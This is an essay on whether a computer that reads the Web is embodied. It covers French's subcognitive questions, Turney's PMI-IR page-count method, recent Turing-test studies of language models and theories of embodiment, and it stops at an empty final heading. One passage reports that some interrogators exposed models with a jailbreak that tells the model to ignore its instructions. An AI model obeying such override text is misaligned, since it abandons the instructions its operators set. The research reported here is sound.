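# Is a computer that reads the Web still disembodied? Embodiment, sensing and grounded meaning in text-based systems

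## Why would anyone say that a computer with Web access is not disembodied?

Embodiment is the condition of having a body. In philosophy and cognitive science, the word usually also implies that a creature's body shapes what it can perceive, think and understand. A computer that only takes in and prints out text seems to be the clearest example of something without a body. This came into dispute in 2001, when Peter Turney, an artificial intelligence researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, used the World Wide Web to answer questions that the psychologist Robert French had written to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. Some of Turney's colleagues accepted the answers but objected to his calling the machine disembodied, saying that a computer with access to the whole Web is not really disembodied.

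The remark can mean several things, and who won the argument depends on which one the colleagues meant. It still matters because many of today's AI programs learned most of what they can do from text. Here, *text-based system* means any program whose only inputs and outputs are strings of text, from Turney's search-query program to a chatbot with no camera or microphone.

### The test and the missing body

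The dispute starts from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes this test, now called the Turing Test, if the interrogator cannot tell the two apart more reliably than by guessing.

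Turing chose typing because he wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so that a machine would lose nothing by lacking skin or a voice. He thought a machine could be educated without legs or eyes, and pointed to Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that a pupil and a teacher need only be able to communicate in both directions.

French denied that typing draws any such line. He first made the case in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988) and developed it in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). Over a lifetime, he argued, people build up a vast network of mostly unconscious associations, and much of it comes from having a human body in a human culture. Some questions open a window on that network. He named them *subcognitive* questions, and they look harmless:

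- How nice, from 1 to 10, is the smell of freshly baked bread? Of a wet bath towel? Of a hospital corridor?
- How good a name is "Flugly" for a glamorous film actress? For a child's teddy bear?
- How good are banana peels as musical instruments?

Most people answer these questions immediately, and people from the same culture give similar answers. "Flugly" is a terrible name for the actress. French explained that it suits the bear because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", and because the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling, which is endearing in things for children. The word isn't in any dictionary, and no rule produces the rating. Programmers could store the answers to some of these questions in advance, but people can always invent more. French thought the only realistic way for a machine to answer them all as people do was to have lived as people do.

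The interrogator compares both players' answers with those of other people. In the 1988 version, she uses an assistant's answers. By 1990 she polls a group of people beforehand, and in French's *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) she builds a full statistical profile of human answers from a large random sample. She judges the player whose answers are closer to the profile to be the human. The 2000 paper also added questions about the body. One asks the players to press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers. (The ring fingers will not separate.) Another asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup, a slap, cold water on the head or a foot waking up from sleep. Everyone French had asked said it felt most like a foot waking up.

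French objected to the Turing test because he thought only something very like a human could pass it. He was not arguing that machines cannot be intelligent. He compared the test to one used by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. They count something as flying only if their radar cannot tell it from a seagull, so a helicopter would fail. Turney agreed that the test was too narrow but disagreed with French's argument, because he thought a machine with no body could answer French's questions.

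### The objection and Turney's reply

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) turned eleven of French's sample questions into queries to AltaVista, a search engine that then indexed about 350 million Web pages. He converted the page counts into ratings, which an informal survey suggested were human-like, and concluded that a disembodied computer can answer subcognitive questions.

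The counts he used are an example of *co-occurrence statistics*, which record how often words appear near one another in text and serve as a measure of how strongly people associate them. If "nice" appears near mentions of the ocean's smell more often than "bad" does, the ocean gets a good rating, and the computer doesn't need a smell sensor to produce it.

His colleagues agreed that the answers seemed human. Most of their objections were about method, such as the informality of the survey. One objection was that the computer was "not really disembodied", because it had access to the whole Web.

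Turney conceded that the Web lets a computer draw, at second hand, on a great deal of what people have lived through and written down, but he thought that calling it embodied would be going too far. He quoted a line attributed to the essayist Logan Pearsall Smith, "People say life is the thing, but I prefer reading". As an avid reader he sympathised, but he did not agree that reading is an adequate substitute for having a body. He added that researchers in situated robotics, who try to build intelligence into machines that act in physical surroundings, would certainly not count such a computer as embodied.

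This argument is weak. Turney did not define a body, so he gave no reason why a network connection falls short of one, and the roboticists' likely opinion shows only that others would probably agree with him. His defense of his small survey a paragraph later is more useful. He notes there that querying the Web is itself a kind of surrogate for surveying a large human population, and he saw that this revived his colleagues' objection. French's interrogator gets her standard by polling people with bodies, and Turney's computer in effect consulted similar people through their writing. Bodies therefore did help produce the answers, but they were the bodies of the people who wrote the text.

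### Three things the objection could mean

On the strongest reading of the colleagues' remark, a computer with Web access has a body of some kind. This is the *body claim*. If it is true, Turney has not refuted French's prediction that disembodied machines would fail, because Turney tested an embodied machine.

French allowed that someone might in theory build a machine that could fall off bicycles and taste strawberries, but he assumed that no computer would be able to do so in the foreseeable future. If a network connection is enough to meet his requirement, though, any office computer with a browser already met it in 2001, and the requirement excluded almost no computers.

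In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a reply to Turney, French and Labiouse (2001) explained "disembodied" as not having a body like ours and not having experienced the world as humans have. By that standard, Turney's computer was disembodied whatever it was connected to. French's own examples are stricter still. He argued that the Turing test would expose a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees, because cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would all have been different for it. A computer with Web access differs from us much more than that. Saying that such a computer has a body therefore defends French's claim that "a disembodied computer will fail" by giving "disembodied" a meaning he did not intend.

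The more modest *sensing claim* is that the Web works as a sensory channel for the computer, whether or not the computer has a body. French treated having a human body and experiencing the world as one condition, because people experience the world through their bodies. The sensing claim separates the two. If it is right, Turney's machine had some experience of the world, so it could not show that such experience is unnecessary, but it could still show that a body is unnecessary.

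This argument depends largely on what counts as sensing. Someone who reads that fresh bread smells wonderful has learned about bread by *testimony*, that is, from what somebody wrote, without smelling any. Anyone who claims that a computer senses the world through the Web has to explain either why its contact with the Web is more than testimony or why testimony is enough.

Another view, the *substitute claim*, is that Web text carries enough human experience to substitute for a body without being one. On this reading, the colleagues' remark explains Turney's result rather than undermining it. The computer was disembodied but drew on the writing of people who were not, and Turney's refutation can stand, provided the answers were good enough. French and Labiouse tried his technique on new questions and said they were not. Turney's own view is close to the substitute claim, since he thought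 his results suggested that a lot of subcognitive knowledge is latent in human writing. This is consistent with his denial that reading can replace a body, as long as the text only has to substitute for a body in answering typed questions.

French later softened his position. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he returned to the finger experiment and observed that somebody had almost certainly done it and might well have posted the result online, where a program that gathers Web pages could find it. He also asked whether a machine with a complete record of a person's lifetime sensory input might build a network of associations similar enough to the person's to pass the test. Later the same year, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he was again convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because interrogators could still ask about thousands of other bodily quirks.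 But he also imagined a computer that admits to being one and compares itself to a priest who counsels engaged couples. The priest knows marriage only second-hand, from a lifetime of talking to married people, but still has real insight to offer. This is very nearly the substitute claim, which French accepted for useful conversation but rejected for perfect imitation.

### From page counts to language models

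In 2001, Turney's method accessed the Web by sending queries to AltaVista, which returned the number of matching pages. The method used only these counts, not the text of the pages. These exchanges did not change the procedure, but the method could not answer any questions without the connection.

A *language model* is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. During training, the network guesses the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the guess with what the writer wrote and adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better guess more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous body of writing that includes much of the Web. Like Turney's queries, the network relies on which words occur together, but it responds to whole passages rather than a few words at a time. It also retains what it learned in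 training, so it can rate the smell of a hospital corridor without being connected to the Web or anything else.

This makes the colleagues' objection harder to apply. They said that the computer *has* access to the Web, while an offline language model only *had* it, through its training data. If the Web was the model's body or sense organ, the model has since lost it. That seems to count against the body claim. It counts less against the sensing claim, since a person who goes blind keeps what they learned by seeing. It doesn't count against the substitute claim, which requires only that the experience made it into the text.

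Two later kinds of system are *multimodal* models and *Web agents*. Multimodal models learn from images, sound or video as well as text, so they are not text-based systems. A Web agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads a page, takes an action such as clicking a link or posting a message, and reads what comes back. Like Turney's computer, it has a live connection to the Web, but it can also change what it is connected to, so it probably has the strongest claim to a body of any text-based system.

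There is a separate worry that a faster connection or more text may not remove. In a text-based system, the word "lemon" is linked to "sour" and "yellow", which are also words. *Symbol grounding* is the name for whatever links a symbol to the thing it stands for without consisting only of more symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind, however sensibly people can interpret the results. He therefore wanted a harder test without the screen, in which a robot has to cope with the world as well as answer questions about it. French replied that this was unnecessary, because typed questions would be enough to expose a missing body.

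The evidence on that last point now goes against French, at least where the interrogators are ordinary people. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, as the human in 73% of its games when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and in 36% when they did not. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine.

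Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the exercise in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges did exactly as well as chance when they based a verdict on signs of bodily or sensory contact with the world, though only 14 of the 178 rounds involved such verdicts. They did slightly better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes.

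In contrast, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) also set no time limit, but only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Temtsin suggested that models succeeded in other experiments because the games were short. That cannot fully explain the difference, because the Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The Finnish study may have had a different result because it used a newer model.

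None of these studies ran the test French described, in which the interrogator prepares a long list of questions and compares the replies with statistics on how people answered the same questions in a poll. The studies' interrogators made up questions as they went along and had no polling data. The results undermine the idea that anyone can detect a missing body just by asking about smells or sore feet, but French's prepared interrogator would be harder to fool.

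## Can statistics of Web text answer questions meant to reveal a missing body?

Nobody seems to have published the results of testing a language model on French's list of questions. The only program that has answered part of the list is one Turney described in 2001, and his method is simple enough to check by hand.

### How PMI-IR turns page counts into ratings

Turney built the program, PMI-IR, to find synonyms. The name joins *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how strongly two things go together, to *information retrieval*, which here means a search engine. A typical task is to decide which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". The program gives every choice a score:

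score(choice) = log₂ [ p(problem & choice) / ( p(problem) × p(choice) ) ]

The "problem" is the given word, "levied", and p stands for probability. If "levied" and "imposed" occurred independently, the probability of finding them together would equal the product in the denominator, so the fraction would be 1 and the score 0. The more often the two words appear together, the higher the score.

The program only has to find the highest score, so Turney could shorten the formula. Dropping the logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores. He could also drop p(problem), because it is the same for all four choices. That leaves p(problem & choice) / p(choice), which is the probability of seeing "levied" given that "imposed" is there. He estimated it from the number of pages, or hits, that AltaVista returned:

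score(choice) = hits(problem NEAR choice) / hits(choice)

NEAR was an AltaVista command that limited a search to pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other. Opposites, like synonyms, often appear near each other, so "small" might score as well as "large" for "big". Turney reduced this problem by excluding pages where "not" appeared near either word. "Levied" then appeared near "imposed" on 2,299 of 1,147,535 pages, a score of about 0.002. The next-best choice, "believed", scored less than a fiftieth of that.

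PMI-IR correctly answered 59 of 80 synonym questions (73.75%) from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. In a second test, each word appeared in a sentence. In one, farmers "tap" maple syrup from trees, and the right answer is "drain", not "knock". Turney added one word from the sentence to each query, and the program answered 37 of 50 questions correctly.

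Someone has to turn each of French's rating questions into search queries, and Turney did this himself. He thought he could supply the conscious reasoning because only unconscious associations were in dispute. To avoid adjusting the queries until the answers looked right, he allowed himself one try per question and fixed the conversion to a 1–10 scale before he searched.

For smells, he compared how often "nice" and "bad" appeared near the phrase on pages that also contained the word "smell":

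rating = 1 + 9 × p(nice) / ( p(nice) + p(bad) )

AltaVista found 45,360 suitable pages for the ocean. "Nice" appeared near "ocean" on 270 of them and "bad" on 107. The total of 45,360 cancels out of the calculation, which leaves 270 / (270 + 107), or about 0.72. Multiplying this by nine and adding one gives 7.4 on a scale of 1 to 10, and Turney reported a 7.

For musical instruments he used the plain formula and counted how often each object appeared near the phrase "musical instruments". Banana peels appeared near it on 1 of 2,998 pages, coconut shells on 5 of 1,880, and radios on 1,253 of 1,006,207. He then rescaled the three scores so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10. Radios scored 4, although the exact counts give about 4.5.

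This stretching gives one item in every list a 1 and another a 10, whatever the items are. If French had asked only about banana peels, custard and wet newspapers, one of them would have scored 10 as an instrument.

### How much evidence the eleven answers had

Turney printed his counts, so anyone can see how many pages each rating depended on.

| Item | Pages with the association | Rating |
|---|---|---|
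| "Flugly" for a glamorous actress | 1 | 1 |
| "Flugly" for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film | 4 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 421 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 1 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 10 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 4 |
| Smell of newly cut grass | 1 | 10 |
| Smell of freshly baked bread | 8 | 10 |
| Smell of a wet bath towel | 0 | 5 |
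| Smell of the ocean | 377 | 7 |
| Smell of a hospital corridor | 0 | 5 |

Only three of the eleven answers depend on more than eight pages. The towel and the corridor each got a 5 because Turney had decided beforehand to give a 5 to any phrase with no hits for either "nice" or "bad". The program had no information about how either one smells, and a 5 happened to look reasonable. The 10 for cut grass comes from a single page. If its writer had used "bad" instead of "nice", the rating would have been 1.

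The "Flugly" answers have a different problem. Few people had used that name on the Web, so Turney searched for "Flu*", where the asterisk could match up to five more characters. This probably picked up many teddy bears called Fluffy, which is close to French's own explanation of why the name suits a bear. For the actress, the search found only one page, about a milk advertising campaign with a "glamorous actress". It had matched "Fluid" in the name of the campaign's owner, the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Turney reported this himself. Without that page, the actress would still have got a 1, but the accountant would have moved from 2 to 3, because every rating depends on the lowest score in its list.

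Turney answered 11 of the 23 rating items French had published. He left out eight smells, including burning rubber and yogurt, and the items on dry leaves as hiding places, marbles as eyes, newspapers as fly swatters and banana splits as medicine.

Turney's defense was that French had made a claim about what is possible in principle, so a rough first attempt was enough to cast doubt on it. I think that is fair for the ocean and the teddy bear, where the program drew on associations that many people had written down. For most of the others, nobody can tell whether the answer came from the text or from luck.

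### French and Labiouse's tests

French and Labiouse tested PMI-IR on their own questions, asking it to rate lawyers as sharks, stones, telephones, slimeballs and various other things. They gave the same task to 26 undergraduates at Willamette University. The students' best matches included slimeballs, bastards, sharks and dogs, and their worst included kangaroos, birds and telephones. PMI-IR put computers, cats and telephones at the top. It rated slimeballs lowest, at 1.06, just below bastards at 1.15 and kangaroos at 1.17. It rated lawyers as children higher than anything else they tried.

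They then had it rate ten traditional Jewish and nine traditional Arab first names for an Israeli minister and, separately, for a Palestinian one. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. "Ariel" got the highest rating of the 19 names for both jobs. To avoid politics, they repeated the test with ten men's and ten women's names for a father and for a mother. The correlation was 0.99, and "John" got the highest rating for both parents. They had no human ratings for the names, but people would clearly rate them differently for the two roles in each test.

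Some of this failure may come from the formula rather than the text. Turney could drop the frequency of the problem word because it was the same for every choice. In the lawyer test it varies, because each question pairs "lawyers" with a different word, such as "sharks" or "slimeballs". If French and Labiouse followed his pattern for instruments, they divided every count by the number of pages that mention lawyers, and words common on the Web would have scored higher for that reason alone. This fits the results, because "computers" and "children" scored high while "kangaroos" and "slimeballs" scored low. It would also explain why John came first twice. The full formula corrects for how common a word is, though it might still not have ranked "slimeballs" first.

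This excuse does not apply to two of their findings. French and Labiouse pointed out that texts mentioning a father usually mention a mother nearby, so any name close to one word tends to be close to the other. They also had the program rate how "intelligent" various things are, and the dropped word stays the same across those ratings, as it did in Turney's own questions. The program rated people above flowers and walls, but it rated cows above Americans, and dogs and dolphins far above cows, Americans and George Bush.

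French and Labiouse had an explanation for why a program could do so well on synonyms and so badly here. Good writers avoid repeating words, so someone describing a blunder will soon call it a mistake or a mishap, and the synonyms end up close together. French and Labiouse called this *attributional* similarity. Rating one thing as another depends on *relational* similarity, which means finding a situation that both things fit. Their example was rating a banana split as medicine, an item that Turney had skipped. Hardly anyone writes about the two together, but people can rate the idea easily because they remember a doctor bringing ice cream after a tonsil operation, or a mother buying a sundae to cheer up a disappointed child. French and Labiouse therefore did not accept that the problem was a lack of data, which more Web pages might fix.

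They also argued that a better program would not save Turney's case. The interrogator keeps up with research, so she knows about PMI-IR. After polling people, she runs every question through the program and uses only those that it doesn't answer as people do. On this view, the machine can avoid detection only if no such questions remain.

### French's later view of machines with more data

In 2001, French and Labiouse thought it was most likely impossible to get meaning and context from more sophisticated processing of co-occurrence counts. By 2012, French had softened his position. The machine he imagined in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* had recordings of what hundreds of thousands or even millions of people had seen, heard, read and said, and perhaps later data on touch and smell. He mentioned a home where cameras and microphones had captured about 85% of a child's waking life up to age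 three. With enough data like this, he thought, a machine might be able to work out whether "Flugblogs" is a better name for a computer company or for air-filled bags that people tie to their feet to cross swamps. In 2000 he had used the same word to argue that nobody could program in all the answers. His change of position doesn't extend to text-based systems, though, because the machine he imagined also has pictures and sound.

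The argument in the other paper of that year, French (2012), does cover them. French compared two generations of chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second. By 2012 a leading program for handheld devices, Pocket Fritz 4, examined about 20,000. French thought pressure for efficiency could turn crude search into something with internal representations of the board, and eventually into a minimal understanding of some positions. He expected people to concede one day that computers understand things, if not in the way we do. This argument does not require a body. The quirks he still expected to expose a machine included mental ones, such as how long people take to multiply large numbers.

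### Putting similar questions to language models

Language models do the more sophisticated processing that French and Labiouse doubted. PMI-IR checked only whether two words appeared within ten words of each other on a page, so it could not distinguish "her father, John" from "her mother, John". A language model can, and since hardly anyone writes the second phrase, its training pushes it to learn which names go with which parent.

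PMI-IR and an offline language model also differ in their access to the Web. *Variations of the Turing Test* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) described the Web as the largest available stand-in for the background knowledge that a person gathers over a lifetime, but noted that using it during a test may count as cheating. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest modeled on the Turing test, required entrants to hand in everything their program needed, so an offline language model could have entered but PMI-IR, which relied on the AltaVista search engine, could not.

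In recent research, the closest match to French's "rate X as Y" questions is the *typicality* rating, in which people judge, for instance, how good an example of a bird a robin is. Researchers used to try to predict these ratings from static word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reviews this research and reports that the embeddings predicted the ratings poorly, while a 2024 study found ChatGPT's ratings comparable to those of human participants. It also cites a 2021 study of earlier language models, whose correlations with people's ratings were only 0.24 to 0.41.

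A related test is SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. Coffee and cup, for example, are closely associated but not similar, a distinction PMI-IR failed to make for fathers and mothers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of LLaMA3-70B, Meta's language model, and reported a correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings after the model was given 72 examples.

 

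The representations in that study diverged from human judgments on some dimensions that depend on sight.

These results bear on the remark by Turney's colleagues. PMI-IR had a live connection to 350 million Web pages and ranked slimeballs last, while language models come much closer to human judgments without a connection. Web access by itself therefore explains little of a system's performance, and much more depends on how the system uses the text. This weakens the claim that such access amounts to a body. It fits the substitute claim, since one system may recover more of the experience in the writing than another.

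Language models' open-ended word associations still differ from people's. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) compared three language models' associations for emotional words with a database of human associations. People answered with wordplay, cultural references and links that nobody else could explain. The models mostly gave predictable answers and tended to reply with a word of the same part of speech.

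French's interrogator picks the player whose answers are closest to the human profile, so she might pick the machine. A system that is trained on the writing of millions of people and leans toward typical answers could easily be closer to the average than any one person is. To catch it, she would have to look for answers that are too typical, which is a different test from the one French described.

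An old objection to Turney's test is stronger when French's questions are put to a language model. Turney's colleagues suspected that some of his hits came from French's own papers. Turney checked the queries with few hits and found none that did. But French's questions and the answers he expected have now been online for years, and a model may well have trained on them, so a fair test needs new questions.

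### Longer conversations and expert judges

Five minutes gives interrogators little time to invent probing questions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a version with 15-minute games, which had 205 participants, 396 games and a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 17%, so they were not just guessing.

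The models were instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the five-minute games, interrogators chose LLaMa as the human 56% of the time with this persona and 38% without it. Some of the success is therefore a matter of style, but not all of it, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is answering at the same time. Jones and Bergen suggested that questions about human experience work badly because the training data are full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces, which is essentially the claim that text can substitute for bodily experience.

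Style misled the Finnish judges too. Segersven and Henttonen counted 23 rounds in which a judge took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human. Two of those judgments were right, 15 were wrong, and in the other six the judge was undecided. The researchers did not coach the model, which had written its own instructions for the role. They had expected passing to be hard in Finland, partly because earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in the country, had trouble passing as majority Finns. French had always said that his questions would exclude people from other cultures, and he did not expect a machine without a body to do well where those people struggle.

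His prediction did better among rock climbers. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, let climbers ask whatever they thought would separate ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation, but talk about bodily experience gave it away. Segersven and Henttonen later summarized the result, writing that the model knew the slang and the facts but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. This was a pilot study of a model from 2023, so a current model might do better. Still, unlike most interrogators, these judges shared a physical practice that they knew in detail.

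Typing also hides many differences between people and machines that listeners can hear in speech. In the spoken Turing test of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human speakers.

### Which of the 2001 objections still apply

French and Labiouse had several complaints about Turney's queries that apply only to his program, since a language model receives the whole question. Turney left "W.C. Fields" out of the accountant question because he thought proper names were too rare, although this one got more hits than "cow". For French and Labiouse, the whole point was how Fields would have drawled "Flugly". Turney's search pattern also cut off the end of "Flugly", losing the "ugly" that makes it a bad name for an actress. "Fluviana", which might suit an actress well, would have got the same rating.

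The banana split example is harder to classify. It is a decisive objection to counting how often two phrases appear together, because "banana split" and "medicine" almost never do. But French and Labiouse explained the human answer with things people commonly write about, such as ice cream after a tonsil operation. A language model doesn't need a page that mentions both banana splits and medicine if it can combine what it learned from separate pages. The example therefore counts against text-trained systems in general only if the relevant experience never gets written down, and French and Labiouse wrote it down themselves.

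An interrogator who tries out questions in advance and keeps only those the machine fails could expose any system, including the best language models. But if she did the same with one particular woman, keeping only the questions that the woman answered unusually, the woman would look like the machine. A list built this way shows that a candidate differs from the average, but not that the difference comes from lacking a body. She could repair the test by finding a *kind* of question that the machine fails and writing new examples of it. If the machine kept failing those, she would have found a real gap.

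Jones and Bergen's results suggest which gaps a well-informed interrogator would find today. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre or used a *jailbreak*, a trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few people tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game. Still, the result supports French and Labiouse's point that knowing how the machine works helps to expose it. It gives less support to French's larger argument, because a jailbreak can expose a language model but would not help to identify another kind of disembodied mind.

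French and Labiouse objected that PMI-IR had no semantics and no experience of the world, which could still be said of a system that answered every question correctly. Their other general objection concerns questions that people answer by trying something with their own bodies. Text helps with these only if somebody has recorded the result.

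## What does it take to be embodied, and does Web access qualify?

French's finger experiment needs hands, which Turney's computer didn't have. The claim that Web access gives a computer a body doesn't require hands. It requires only a defensible sense of "body" in which a computer has no body offline and gains one by connecting to the Web. If the computer already has a body offline, Web access isn't what makes it embodied.

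Tom Ziemke, a computer scientist at the University of Skövde in Sweden, noticed that many researchers agreed that people think with their bodies but disagreed about which machines, if any, have the right kind of body. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), he sorted the definitions of embodiment in use into six notions: structural coupling, and historical, physical, organism-like, living and social embodiment.

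The phrase "embodied cognition" covers several theories of thinking, most of which say little about bodies, so it does not settle whether Web access counts as embodiment. In 2002 the psychologist Margaret Wilson distinguished six claims, which Ziemke summarizes as follows: thinking depends on the situation, it happens under time pressure, people off-load mental work onto their surroundings, the surroundings are part of the thinking system, thinking is for action, and thinking relies on the body even when detached from the situation. Only the last gives the body an explicit role. Turney's program off-loaded nearly all its work onto AltaVista, so it fits the off-loading claim very well without having a body.

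### Mutual influence

The broadest of Ziemke's notions is *structural coupling*, a relation in which a system and its environment can each change the other's state. The term comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In 1997 the computer scientist Stan Franklin used it to argue that software with no physical body could still be embodied, provided it was an autonomous agent coupled to its surroundings. Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues (1999), in *On Bots and Bacteria*, turned the idea into a formal definition. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, at every time when both exist:

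- some of the states E could be in are able to change the state of X, and
- some of the states X could be in are able to change the state of E.

Their model was the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which either swims smoothly or tumbles in a random new direction. It tumbles less when it meets food, so on the whole it moves toward food. They thought the important thing was how the surroundings affect the bacterium and how it acts on them in return. Flesh and water matter only because they shape that relationship, so software could have the same kind of relationship with a different environment. They were already building a program that treated Web pages as its environment.

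This comes close to the body claim and appeared two years before Turney's paper. Turney's program also meets the definition, because AltaVista's page counts changed the program's state and each query made AltaVista do some work, though it left the pages unchanged. Without the connection, the program would not have been embodied in the Web.

Even a language model with no Web connection is embodied under this definition, which always relates a system to a particular environment. The model takes in a user's typing and changes what is on the user's screen, so it is embodied in that exchange. A pocket calculator qualifies in the same way. If Turney's colleagues meant embodiment in this sense, they were right, but the same is true of any computer in use.

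A rock can also qualify as embodied. Ziemke repeats Quick and Dautenhahn's example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which is embodied there because the wind acts on it and it alters the flow of the air. Ziemke doubts that many cognitive scientists would call this embodied cognition.

Quick and colleagues wrote that meeting the definition only makes interaction possible and does not guarantee that any of it will be interesting, so they proposed measuring *how* embodied a system is. One option was the total complexity of the system's relationship with its environment over all possible interactions, which would depend partly on how much information passes between them and how much computation their interaction involves. The outcrop would presumably score near the bottom of such a scale. Turney's program would score only a little higher, since it sent a few words at a time and got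 back a number. A Web agent, which reads whole pages and posts replies, would score much higher.

This measure is only a proposal, so nobody can look up the score of a rock or a Web agent. Even a finished scale would measure how much a system interacts with its environment. A computer that processes thousands of share trades a second interacts a great deal, but a high score would not make it any more likely to know how bread smells.

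Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some sense. Even a word processor is, because keystrokes change its state. He also thought it mattered which environment a system is coupled to, and borrowed an example from Maturana. A fly walking over a Rembrandt touches the canvas but does not interact with it as a painting, which exists only in human culture. Riegler similarly argued that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues from the audience, was embodied in physical space but not in arithmetic.

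Turney's program was in much the same position as the fly. It was coupled to the Web's page counts but received none of what people had written about the ocean. A language model that reads the pages is more closely coupled to their content, but this doesn't settle whether it is coupled to the ocean.

### A history of learning in an environment

Riegler's own definition also depends on a system's history. He considers a system embodied if it gained its competence in the environment where it developed and if the two can still affect each other. Ziemke calls this kind of view historical embodiment. Varela and others had argued similarly that knowledge depends on our bodies, language and social history.

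Riegler did not require the environment to be physical, so computer programs could become embodied. He thought that most or all AI programs of the time were not embodied, because engineers had specified the parts and their interactions before the system ran. He called such programs *embedded* in their environment. He gave the example of simulations in which artificial creatures seek "food" and avoid an "enemy". Those labels make sense only to the programmer, because the creatures never had to find out what was edible or dangerous.

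Turney's program fails this test even with its Web connection, since Turney chose the formula, the search terms and the words "nice" and "bad". Language models are harder to classify. The network learned to link "John" to fathers in training, without anyone writing a rule for it, so Riegler's complaint about explicit design applies to it much less. But in ordinary training the text changes the network without being changed by it. Developers also choose the goal of predicting words, whereas Riegler thought an embodied system's goals had to grow out of its own development.

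A Web agent that learned by trial and error on live sites would come closer to embodiment, because its actions would change the pages it learned from. On this definition, a system must acquire its skills through a live connection, not just have one.

### Physical bodies

Many people would say that a body must be physical. Ziemke lists physical embodiment as a separate notion. It rules out software agents, but on its own it is hardly stricter than coupling, since chairs, tables and the granite outcrop all have physical bodies.

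Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, address the objection that every computer is a physical object. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and concede that computers take up space. But they argue that a computation does not depend on the particular machine that carries it out, and that the hardware is only part of its implementation. In theory, a universal computer of the kind Turing described in 1936 can perform any calculation that another computer can, so swapping the hardware leaves the result unchanged.

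As it stands, this argument is too broad because it also applies to robots. A robot's control program is also a computation, and engineers can copy it to another computer just as easily. If portability made a program disembodied, every robot would contain a disembodied mind, and it would be hard to draw Ma and Narayanan's distinction between digital and embodied agents.

A better answer is to ask how much swapping the physical parts changes a system's dealings with the world. Moving Turney's program to another office computer doesn't change its ratings, but replacing a robot's legs with wheels changes where it can go, what it meets and what it can learn. In any case, the reply doesn't help Turney's colleagues. A computer is just as physical without a network cable, so if being a physical object were enough for embodiment, Web access would add nothing.

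Roboticists usually require more of an embodied system than that it be made of matter. Rodney Brooks was a leading figure in the situated robotics that Turney mentioned in his reply. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) distinguishes being situated from being embodied. His robots were situated because they responded to the here and now rather than to abstract descriptions of it. They were embodied because they had bodies and experienced the world directly, so that their actions immediately affected what they sensed. A year earlier, he had written that the practical requirement was to connect the system to the world through sensors, which detect things, and actuators, which act.

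Brooks gave two reasons for insisting on a body. First, researchers who build a real robot cannot assume away faulty sensors or slippery floors, as they can in a simulation. Second, the symbols inside a machine have to "bottom out" somewhere if they are to mean anything. He cited an argument that a program reasoning from the contents of an encyclopedia would never reach that point without a physical connection to the world. For this purpose the Web is a larger encyclopedia, so Turney was probably right about what the roboticists would say.

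It is less clear that sensors and actuators are enough to define embodiment. Ziemke considered making them a separate kind of embodiment but decided against it because he found it hard to define sensors and motors in a way that distinguishes them from other channels of influence. A camera turns events outside the machine into electrical signals, and so does a network card. If both count as sensors, a Web agent has sensors, and by the same reasoning it uses actuators when it clicks. Brooks can still exclude the agent by requiring a connection to the *physical* world, but the exclusion then depends on the word "physical" rather than on whether the agent has sensors.

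### Bodies like ours

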